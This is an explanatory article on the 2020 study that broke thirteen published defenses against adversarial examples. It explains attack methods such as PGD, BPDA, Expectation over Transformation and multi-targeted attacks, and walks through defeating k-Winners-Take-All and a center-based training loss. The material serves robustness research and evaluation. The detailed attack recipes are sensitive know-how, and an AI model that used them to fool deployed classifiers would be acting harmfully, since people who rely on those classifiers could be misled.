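# The 2020 adaptive attacks on thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples

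## What is an adversarial example, and what makes an attack on a defense adaptive?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defenses against such inputs in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Each defense had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and most of the papers already included a test against an attack adapted to the defense. The new attacks broke all thirteen, reducing accuracy under attack to well below the reported figures and, in most cases, to about the level of a model with no defense.

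These defenses were meant to stop small changes to an input from making a classifier mislabel it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a standard image-recognition network that correctly labels a picture "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight but carefully chosen change to the pixels. Formally, given a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance.

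Researchers mostly measure how close two images are with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the images, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. A change can be small under one norm and large under another. For example, a color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.031, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, and an ℓ0 distance of 1,024, the maximum. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ0 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, which is also the maximum. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for all three norms and noted that none of them perfectly measures what people see as similar.

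The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so every value can move up or down by up to eight levels. MNIST, a much easier collection of grayscale handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are also often used.

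All thirteen defenses were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and how the defense works. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes.

A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 model. Robust accuracy is a much less reliable figure than clean accuracy because it records how often one particular attack failed. A better attack can only lower it, so it is an upper limit on the true robustness. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative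 Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, lowered the robust accuracy of the public CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's laboratory to 44.03% at the same bound, a small correction compared with those for the thirteen defenses.

### Projected gradient descent, one pixel at a time

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and the model answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: logits of 5, 3 and 1 become roughly 87%, 12% and 2%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, which in terms of the logits is

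L = −z_y + log(Σ e^(z_i))

If the first class is the true one, the loss here is about 0.14. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, does so in small steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Under an ℓ∞ bound the update is

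x_(i+1) = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) )

where α is the step size and Proj moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (Since the attack climbs, "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

Take one pixel value of 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The permitted range runs from 0.4686 to 0.5314. Suppose that the gradient is positive for five steps and then turns negative:

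| Step | Sign of gradient | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.5078 | 0.5078 |
| 2 | + | 0.5157 | 0.5157 |
| 3 | + | 0.5235 | 0.5235 |
| 4 | + | 0.5314 | 0.5314 |
| 5 | + | 0.5392 | 0.5314 |
| 6 | − | 0.5235 | 0.5235 |

The projection has no effect until step 5, when the value would otherwise overshoot the allowed range. At step 6 the pixel can move back inside. The real attack applies these steps to all 3,072 values at once, usually from a random starting point inside the range, and may run for hundreds of steps or restart several times. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

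### The other attack tools

PGD fixes the size of the change and searches for the highest loss, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. It minimizes the distance to the original plus a constant c times a loss, and finds a suitable c by binary search. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, then the usual choice, ranked last. Their preferred loss compares logits directly. For an untargeted attack, the corresponding margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. It is −2 in the example above, and becomes positive exactly when the model errs. Comparing logits works better because they change at a fairly even rate, whereas probabilities barely change near a clean image and then change so fast that no single c suits the whole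 search.

Both attacks need a gradient, and some defenses contain a step that has none, such as rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged to compute the output, but replaces that step with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient backward through the network. If the step cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but they usually point in a useful direction.

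Attacks on randomized defenses need a different fix. If a defense resizes each image by a random amount, for example, the gradient computed at one size may be of little use at the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) invented the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, where the camera angle and lighting vary randomly. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a standard ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

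A multi-targeted attack runs a separate search toward each wrong class and keeps the best result. Gowal and colleagues show why this helps, using an example with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Class 2 scores higher than the true class at the left end of the permitted range, while the score of class 1 rises toward the right but never quite overtakes that of the true class. A search on the margin loss that starts in the right half climbs toward class 1 and gets stuck. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while two searches, one toward each wrong class, always succeed.

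The attacker can also target the model's internal representation instead of its labels. A feature adversary is an input x′ that stays close to x but produces, at some inner layer, nearly the same values as a real input from another class. The rest of the model then computes much the same results as it would for that other input. This makes the method useful against detectors, which are defenses or parts of defenses that reject inputs they judge adversarial.

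The remaining tools use less information about the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and tries the resulting inputs on the target. This often works, but Tramèr and colleagues caution that success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights.

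Score-based attacks query the target itself and use only its output scores. The attack in *ZOO* (2017) estimates the gradient by nudging an input value up and down and comparing the outputs. This takes two queries per coordinate, or 6,144 queries for one full gradient on a CIFAR-10 image, according to *GenAttack* (2018).

Decision-based attacks need only the model's final label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image distorted enough that the model misclassifies it. It then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original, keeping only those that leave it misclassified. The attack computes no gradients but needs a very large number of queries. On CIFAR-10, it found changes about as small as those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

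### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The best-known defense uses PGD against itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change δ, and in the outer part, the developer chooses weights θ that keep the resulting loss low on average over the data. The result depends on the attacker being strong. When the same group trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD, at large bounds the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that step produces but had no resistance to PGD.

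Other defenses make the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist near the original input. This is called gradient masking. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced its apparent success to inflated logits. Multiplying the logits 5, 3 and 1 by 100, for example, leaves the model's answers unchanged but reduces the probability of the second class to about e^(−200). In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and could then make the model give a wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST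 images.

### The same defense under two attacks

One proposed defense blurs each image before classifying it, replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. The blur is meant to remove the attacker's small changes. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this defense in two ways in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

The first attack was oblivious, meaning that it ignored the defense, in this case the blur. Adversarial examples were created for the bare classifier F and then fed through the defended model. Of the examples that only just fooled F, 80% no longer caused an error, which makes the defense look good.

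Then they used the same algorithm to attack F(blur(x)), the model that a user would face. The blur averages over a 3-by-3 square, which is the same operation as one more convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the gradient passes through it easily. The average change needed to fool the combined model was no larger than for the undefended classifier.

The second attack is adaptive because the attacker designs it for this one defense, with full knowledge of how the defense works. Here the adaptation took one line. The attacker would have needed BPDA if the pre-processing step had involved rounding, or EOT if it had been random. A fixed set of attacks that runs unchanged on every defended model, such as Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack suite, falls somewhere between the first attack and the second.

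Adapting an attack mostly means choosing which loss function to maximize. Tramèr and colleagues ask that the loss be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Plain cross-entropy, for example, is not consistent against a model with a detector. It is high when the model confidently assigns a wrong label, even if the detector would reject the input, so an attack can maximize it perfectly and still fail.

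### Three earlier warnings

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods from seven papers, including the blur. They considered three attackers, one unaware of the detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. Six of the ten methods were significantly weaker than their authors believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the attacker who knows everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

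One of the detectors they broke would have seemed to work if they had stopped at their first attack. It ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. When they attacked a single function combining the classifier and the detector, 60% of the adversarial examples were still detected. They then rewrote the loss so that many random versions of the network would agree on the same wrong class, and the attack reached 98% success.

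Carlini and Wagner asked researchers proposing new defenses to test them with strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails, report false alarms as well as detections, and test on more datasets than MNIST. They also asked for source code to be released. They could not get the code for seven of the ten detection methods they studied, even after writing to the developers.

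The following year Athalye and two colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. Some had "shattered" gradients, which do not exist or point the wrong way. In others the gradients were random, or shrank to nothing or blew up over a very long computation. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defense combined adversarial training with encoding each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%. BPDA cut this to 30%, below the 47% that the attackers measured for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

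This paper recommended that defenses be evaluated under a realistic threat model, which states explicitly what the attacker knows and may do. It also recommended making claims specific enough to test by giving the accuracy, the bound, and the attacker. The adaptive attack should target the final version of the defense, since an attack on an earlier draft proves little once the defense has changed. The paper also listed symptoms of masked gradients that authors could check for. Gradients may be masked, for instance, if one large step works better than many small ones, if an attacker without gradients beats one who has them, or if an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

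In February 2019, a group that included three of the 2020 study's four authors turned this experience into guidelines, published as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). The guidelines start from Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and which holds that one should assume the adversary knows how the system works. The group saw no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and noted that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having said so plainly in 2017. It advised researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses, and to release the code and trained models so that others can try too.

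The long checklist that follows includes doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the result stays the same, running at least one attack that uses no gradients, and plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change until accuracy reaches zero. Some results are clearly impossible. For example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 can turn any image uniform gray, so no model can do better than guessing at that bound.

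By early 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. However, the guidelines included a warning that their items were "neither necessary nor sufficient", and that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfied every item.

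## Which thirteen defenses were tested, and how were they chosen and attacked?

Tramèr and colleagues posted their study on February 19, 2020, a year after the guidelines appeared. Most of the thirteen defenses were recent. One dates from 2018, seven date from 2019, and five had been accepted to ICLR 2020, which would not take place until late April. In total, six of the papers come from ICLR, four from ICML and three from NeurIPS.

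Twelve of the defenses protect image classifiers, and one protects a speech-recognition system. Five can reject inputs that look suspicious. The rest change the network, its training or the input to try to keep the model's answers correct. One defense comes from *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, in which Verma and Swami changed the way a network represents its classes. They describe the added robustness as a by-product.

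The table groups the thirteen by approach. The last column shows whether the original paper included an attack adapted to the defense.

| Defense | Authors | Venue | Idea | Adaptive evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Xiao, Zhong and Zheng | ICLR 2020 | Keep only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero | Yes |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy | Pang, Xu and colleagues | ICLR 2020 | Train with a loss that pulls each class toward its own fixed target vector | Yes |
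| Error-Correcting Codes | Verma and Swami | NeurIPS 2019 | Train networks on different two-way splits of the classes and combine their answers | No |
| Ensemble Diversity | Pang, Xu and colleagues | ICML 2019 | Train several models together and reward them for making diverse predictions | No, but see below |
| EMPIR | Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan | ICLR 2020 | Take a majority vote of three models with different numerical precision | No, but see below |
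| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas | NeurIPS 2018 | Compress each image to its k largest frequency components | No |
| Mixup Inference | Pang, Xu and Zhu | ICLR 2020 | Blend the input with random other samples and average the predictions | Yes |
| ME-Net | Yang, Zhang and colleagues | ICML 2019 | Discard random pixels and reconstruct the image from the rest | Yes |
| The Odds Are Odd | Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann | ICML 2019 | Reject inputs whose logits shift unusually when noise is added | Yes |
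| Generative Classifiers | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | ICML 2019 | Score each class with a generative model and reject unusual scores | Yes |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Hu, Yu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2019 | Reject an input if noise changes its label or if it is unusually hard to attack | Yes |
| Temporal Dependency | Yang, Li and colleagues | ICLR 2019 | Reject a recording if its first part, transcribed alone, does not match the start of the full transcript | Yes |
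| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Yin, Kolouri and Rohde | ICLR 2020 | Give each class an adversarially trained detector that rejects altered inputs from other classes | Yes |

### Choosing the sample

Tramèr and colleagues could not examine every defense from the previous few years, so they set two conditions. First, the defense had to come from a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so independent reviewers had already found the work interesting and sound. Second, it had to illustrate some concept clearly. If two defenses used the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they chose only one.

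Some of the defenses overlap despite the second condition. The Odds Are Odd and Turning a Weakness into a Strength both test how an input behaves when noise is added, and three of the defenses are ensembles, or groups of models whose predictions are combined. Pang, Xu and Zhu co-wrote three of the thirteen papers. Tramèr and his co-authors acknowledge that they discovered only afterwards that some of the defenses they chose could fail in similar ways.

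Tramèr and colleagues published the results for every defense they initially selected, and they state that they did not choose which cases to present by how the attacks turned out. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested cutting some of the defenses to leave room for fuller analysis of the others, but they kept all thirteen and moved the full evaluations to an appendix. Their attacks succeeded against all thirteen, with no unreported failures among the defenses they selected.

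The thirteen defenses were picked by hand, so breaking all of them is weaker evidence about published defenses in general than breaking a random sample would be. If a fifth of published defenses were sound, thirteen random picks would all be breakable only about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13). The rule about defenses likely to fail in the same situations implies that Tramèr and colleagues were thinking about how each defense would fail when they chose. They may have favored defenses with visible weaknesses, perhaps without meaning to. The conference requirement should have favored stronger defenses, if conference reviewers are good at filtering out weak ones. The paper's own reviewers also raised concerns about how systematic the choice was.

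As another reviewer pointed out, the sample contains few variants of adversarial training, although researchers had published many. There is a good reason to leave them out, since a standard attack usually works on them without adapting. Adversarial training changes how a model learns its weights, but the finished model classifies inputs in the ordinary way. Still, the attacks' success against all thirteen defenses can't be extended to adversarial training, which had held up best until then.

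The sample is much better suited to the narrower claim that a defense can pass peer review, include an adaptive evaluation and still be badly overrated. One example is enough to prove this. The sample has several, from different research groups and all three conferences, so it is hard to blame one careless paper or set of reviewers.

### How many had already faced an adaptive attack?

Nine of the thirteen papers had claimed an adaptive evaluation, according to a talk Tramèr gave in August 2020 for the computing association USENIX. A common summary of the study, shared by at least one of its NeurIPS reviewers, is that all thirteen had. The abstract can be read this way, since Tramèr and colleagues write there that they could circumvent the thirteen defenses "despite attempting to perform evaluations using adaptive attacks". In the body of the paper they write "nearly all", which somewhat overstates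 nine of thirteen (69%).

Tramèr and colleagues' individual evaluations identify three of the other four, reporting no explicit adaptive evaluation in the papers on Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, EMPIR and Error-Correcting Codes. The fourth appears to be the paper on Ensemble Diversity, since the attacks they describe from its evaluation are PGD and closely related methods.

The original paper on Error-Correcting Codes confirms that this defense belongs among the four. Verma and Swami call their attack procedures "standard". They gave the attacker full access to the model and ran PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a version of Carlini-Wagner that first multiplies the image by a constant slightly below 1. They chose a fourth attack because it was at or near the top of public leaderboards for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in mid-2019. All four attacks already existed, and Verma and Swami do not describe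 adapting any of them to their defense. They knew about the 2019 guidelines, which they cite when arguing that their model does not mask its gradients.

The line between adaptive and standard attacks is blurry, and some of the thirteen papers are hard to classify. EMPIR is listed as having no adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found in its code that the attack used a BPDA-style gradient estimate. Ensemble Diversity is also listed as having none, but Tramèr and colleagues saw no need to adapt the standard attacks to it, because the defense changes only the training. Mixup Inference includes an attack presented as adaptive, but it averaged the adversarial examples from several non-adaptive attacks and worked no better than those attacks did.

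The study's main criticism is that researchers ran adaptive attacks, but badly. At most nine of the thirteen defenses are evidence for this. The other four are examples of the older problem that the 2017 and 2018 papers had already exposed.

In the same talk, Tramèr compared the count with 0 of 10 for 2017 and 2 of 7 for 2018. The rise from 0% to 29% to 69% probably reflects a real improvement, but the three samples are quite different. The ten defenses from 2017 were all detectors, because Carlini and Wagner had taken the first seven papers released on detecting adversarial examples. The seven from 2018 appear to be the seven of nine that Athalye and colleagues circumvented, without the two that held up. The samples are also so small that reclassifying one paper from 2018 would move that year's figure by 14 percentage points.

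### From reading the paper to breaking the defense

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable despite its tests. They then studied the source code, which they could download or obtain on request in all thirteen cases.

From this reading they formed hypotheses and tested them. For instance, if a defense trained its model with an unusual loss function, they first guessed that the standard cross-entropy loss would give an attacker poor gradients on that model. The obvious experiment was to attack with a loss that matches the one used in training.

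The researchers usually built the final attack iteratively. They wrote a loss function on which gradient descent could plausibly succeed, chose a method for optimizing it, ran the attack, and used what they learned to revise the loss or the method. They started as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when something simpler had failed, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it goes wrong and every extra component can introduce mistakes.

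Each attack kept to the threat model that the defense was claimed to withstand, including the norm used to measure perturbation size. By default the attacks were untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counted as a success, because a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

Keeping the original norms makes it fair to compare a defense's published accuracy with its accuracy under the new attack, but the thirteen results do not form a ranking because the limits on the attacks differ. Most of the CIFAR-10 results use an ℓ∞ bound of about 8/255, while the one for Ensemble Diversity uses 0.01, less than a third as large. Changes to the input are measured by the number of changed pixels for Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, and by the largest change to the sound wave for Temporal Dependency.

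### Why they published the failed attempts

Earlier papers that broke defenses usually presented only the final, successful attack, without explaining how the attackers had found it or what else they had tried. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this omission contributed to the weak evaluations they found. Researchers often took an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense and ran it on their own defense without considering what needed to change.

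They therefore described each evaluation in the order it happened, including hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. Each account ends with the lessons they drew from that attack. They encourage readers to pause after the description of a defense and think about how they would attack it.

Breaking the thirteen defenses required no new techniques. Athalye and colleagues had needed to develop some of their own tools in 2018, but by 2020 all the necessary tools had been published. One NeurIPS reviewer counted this as a weakness of the 2020 paper because it made the technical part less novel. It also strengthens the criticism of the original evaluations, because with few exceptions, the people who proposed these defenses could have found the same weaknesses with tools available to them.

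Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks so that others could reproduce the results and re-examine other defenses. Before doing so, they contacted each defense's authors, and they did not believe that any deployed system relied on one of the thirteen defenses. They accepted that someone might adapt their methods to break a real system, but judged that the paper would help people who build defenses far more than malicious attackers.

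### What counted as a break

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each original evaluation was sound and, if it was not, to show how to build a stronger attack. They counted a defense as circumvented if they could bring its accuracy substantially below the published figure, but set no numerical threshold for "substantially". They were not trying to reduce every model's accuracy to zero.

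The thirteen breaks are not equally damaging to the ideas behind the defenses. ME-Net, for instance, counts as circumvented even though the attackers concluded that its training makes the model somewhat robust.

They also left open whether some version of these techniques could improve robustness, but thought anyone claiming so must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

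## Why did a new activation function and a new training loss fail to protect the model?

k-Winners-Take-All and Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy each replace one ordinary part of an image classifier. The first changes the activation function, which determines what each layer of the network passes on to the next, and the second changes the training loss. Both changes gave standard attacks poor gradients while leaving the adversarial examples in place.

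### How k-Winners-Take-All breaks up the loss

Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes on the rest. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that passes on only the largest values in a layer:

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

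Here y is the list of all N values the layer produces, and k is a fixed fraction γ of N, rounded down. The strongest reported results came with γ = 0.1, which sets nine out of ten values to zero.

Suppose a layer has two values, 1.000 and 0.999, and k is 1, so only the larger value is passed on. The next layer multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by −3 and adds the results, giving 3. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two values, the result becomes −3. With ReLU, both values would be passed on, and the result would change only from 0.003 to −0.003.

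A real network has thousands of values in every layer, and a swap among the winners in an early layer can change the winners in all the later ones. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes the set of winners. Training still works because different training images activate mostly different sets of neurons, so each weight update changes the winners for only a few images and the total loss stays fairly smooth.

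"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" acknowledged that attackers had beaten earlier forms of gradient masking. It aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find, "evasive rather than eliminated", and argued that earlier defenses had failed because attackers could approximate the hidden gradient. One such attack, BPDA, needs a smooth replacement for the component that hides the gradient, and the researchers knew of none for k-Winners-Take-All. Even if one existed, they argued, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would accumulate.

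### What the original tests missed

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 alongside those of the 2020 attack. For the last row, Tramèr and colleagues list a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, slightly below the figure in the original table.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Under the 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not attacked |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
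| ReLU, adversarially trained | 83.5% | 43.6% | not attacked |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The claimed figures come from attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

To see why, they moved a clean image by at most 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the gap between the logit of the true class and the next highest logit. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a different level, stayed there for a while and jumped again. A gradient gives only the slope of the current level and no information about the jumps, which matter far more. Moving a pixel by 8/255 in 20 steps takes about 0.16% per step, which is more than the whole distance plotted.

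Xiao and colleagues also ran transfer attacks. The plain k-Winners-Take-All model kept 62.6% accuracy against adversarial examples made on a different network, and examples made on an independently trained copy of the target were also less effective than gradient attacks. This looked reassuring because a known symptom of masked gradients is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.

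However, a transfer attack is a poor test of this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best ones usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. They thought the biggest omission was an attack that queries the defended model directly. Their example was an undefended network whose logits are rounded very finely. Its gradients are zero or undefined, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two points some distance apart.

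### Averaging over a neighborhood

They therefore needed an attack that followed the trend across many levels at once. At each step, they drew 20,000 random points around the current image, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, and combined the results into one average direction. They ran the attack for 100 steps, or about two million model evaluations per image. It reduced the plain model's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained model's to 0.16%.

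This is essentially EOT applied to a model that makes no random choices, with the attacker supplying the randomness. The argument about BPDA doesn't apply to it, because the attacker doesn't need a smooth stand-in for each layer. The average loss over a neighborhood is smooth even when the loss itself has many jumps.

The paper is unclear about what exactly the attack averages. The text proposes querying the model and estimating gradients from finite differences, meaning differences in the loss between pairs of points. But the printed formula averages gradients:

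g(x) = 2/(σM) · Σ [ ∇L(x + δ, y) + ∇L(x − δ, y) ]

where M is 20,000, σ is 8/255, and the sum runs over M/2 random shifts δ. A standard finite-difference estimate would be

g(x) = 1/(σ²M) · Σ δ · [ L(x + δ, y) − L(x − δ, y) ]

On a smooth loss, both formulas estimate the same direction. They differ by a constant factor, but PGD under an ℓ∞ bound uses only the sign. On a loss with jumps, they can point in opposite directions. For example, suppose the loss repeatedly slopes down by 0.2 over a distance of 0.001 and then jumps up by 0.3. The gradient is −200 on every slope, so the average of any number of gradients is also −200. But moving forward by 0.06 crosses 60 jumps and raises the loss by 6, a slope of +100. An attacker who wants to raise the loss should follow the +100 estimate.

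The attack probably used finite differences, since that would match the hypothesis that led to it, and the σ in the printed formula has no purpose in a plain average of gradients. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for secml-torch, an open-source library for testing models against attacks, adapts the same attack and describes it as using finite differences and no white-box gradients. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats the attack as white-box PGD with an averaging technique, and states that Tramèr and his co-authors suggested a query-based attack but never tried one.

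### Worse than adversarial training alone

In the original evaluation, k-Winners-Take-All raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 43.6% to 50.7%. The stronger attack reduced the k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy to almost zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ReLU network's 43.6% was measured with weaker attacks. But a stronger attack probably wouldn't lower that figure much, since the gradients of an ordinary network are informative and the improved loss of Gowal and colleagues had only slightly lowered the accuracy of the public model from Mądry's laboratory.

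Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, but the jagged loss of a k-Winners-Take-All network makes PGD fail during training as well as testing. The network therefore learns to resist only the weak examples that PGD finds. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps in the loss create new adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently correct. Athalye and colleagues had already seen a defense weaken adversarial training in 2018, and ME-Net did too.

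### Later tests of k-Winners-Take-All

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 images while developing a way to diagnose failed attacks automatically. Accuracy was 67% under the original attack, and 35% and 28% under two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. It fell to 9% when they averaged over 2,000 nearby points, a tenth as many as in the 2020 attack, and fixed some other problems. Their diagnostics indicated that a longer or smoother attack could have reduced accuracy further.

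They also found a simple programming fault in the original attack. Its PGD code returned the last point it reached instead of the best one, so on 23% of the images it found an adversarial example and then discarded it. In the secml-torch tutorial's five-image example, an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model classifies all five images correctly under ordinary PGD, three when the attack keeps its best point, and one when the attack also averages over 300 nearby points.

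Other researchers have kept working with competing neurons. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* divides the neurons into small blocks with one winner each, and adds randomness. Xiao and colleagues had tested local competition without randomness and found it less robust than k-Winners-Take-All.

### Classifying by the nearest center

The second defense changes the training loss, and so what the network learns to produce, but not the activation function. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) started from earlier evidence that robust learning needs more training examples than ordinary learning. They could not add examples, but thought they could make better use of the existing ones by training the network to give examples of the same class very similar internal representations.

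They gave each class a fixed center μ, a point in the space of the network's internal features. All the centers are equally far from the origin, and the angles between them are as wide as possible. Training pulls the features g(x) of each image toward the center of its class by minimizing what they call the Max-Mahalanobis center loss:

L = ½ · ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

The trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest center. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, almost the same as that of a network trained with cross-entropy. After 50 steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for the cross-entropy network.

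To obtain class probabilities, the model uses the negative squared distances to the centers as logits and applies softmax. When Tramèr and colleagues looked at these logits, the largest was usually near 0 and all the others were near −200. The geometry explains these numbers. With ten classes and centers at distance 10 from the origin, any two centers are about 14.9 apart, and the square of that is about 222. (The 2020 paper prints the logits as plain distances, but only squared distances fit.)

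A smaller example with three classes and two-dimensional features shows why standard attacks work poorly. The centers are A = (10, 0), B = (−5, 8.66) and C = (−5, −8.66), and A is the true class.

| Features | Squared distance to A | to B | to C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), the clean image | 0 | 300 | 300 | A |
| (15, 0), moved away from A | 25 | 475 | 475 | A |
| (4, 3.46), moved toward B | 48 | 108 | 228 | A |
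| (1, 5.20), moved further toward B | 108 | 48 | 228 | B |

For the clean image, the logits are 0, −300 and −300. Softmax gives classes B and C a probability of about e^(−300) each, so the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it did for defensive distillation.

Scaling down the logits had been the main step in defeating distillation. Dividing the example's logits by 100 gives 0, −3 and −3, which makes the probabilities 91%, 4.5% and 4.5% and the gradient usable again. On the real model, Tramèr and colleagues found that rescaling reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They took even this small drop as a warning sign, because rescaling should not help an attack that already has good gradients.

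The example suggests one reason why rescaling did not help more. B and C affect the gradient equally at the clean image, so the gradient points midway between them. Features must move 10 units in that direction before A stops being the nearest center, but only 8.66 units if they move straight toward B. With ten centers, the distances are 10 and about 7.5.

The successful attack used the model's own rule for classifying images. For each wrong class i, it minimized

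‖g(x) − μ_i‖²

and kept any result that fooled the model. This multi-targeted attack reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031. It avoids the softmax altogether, and its gradient is large precisely when the features are far from the target center.

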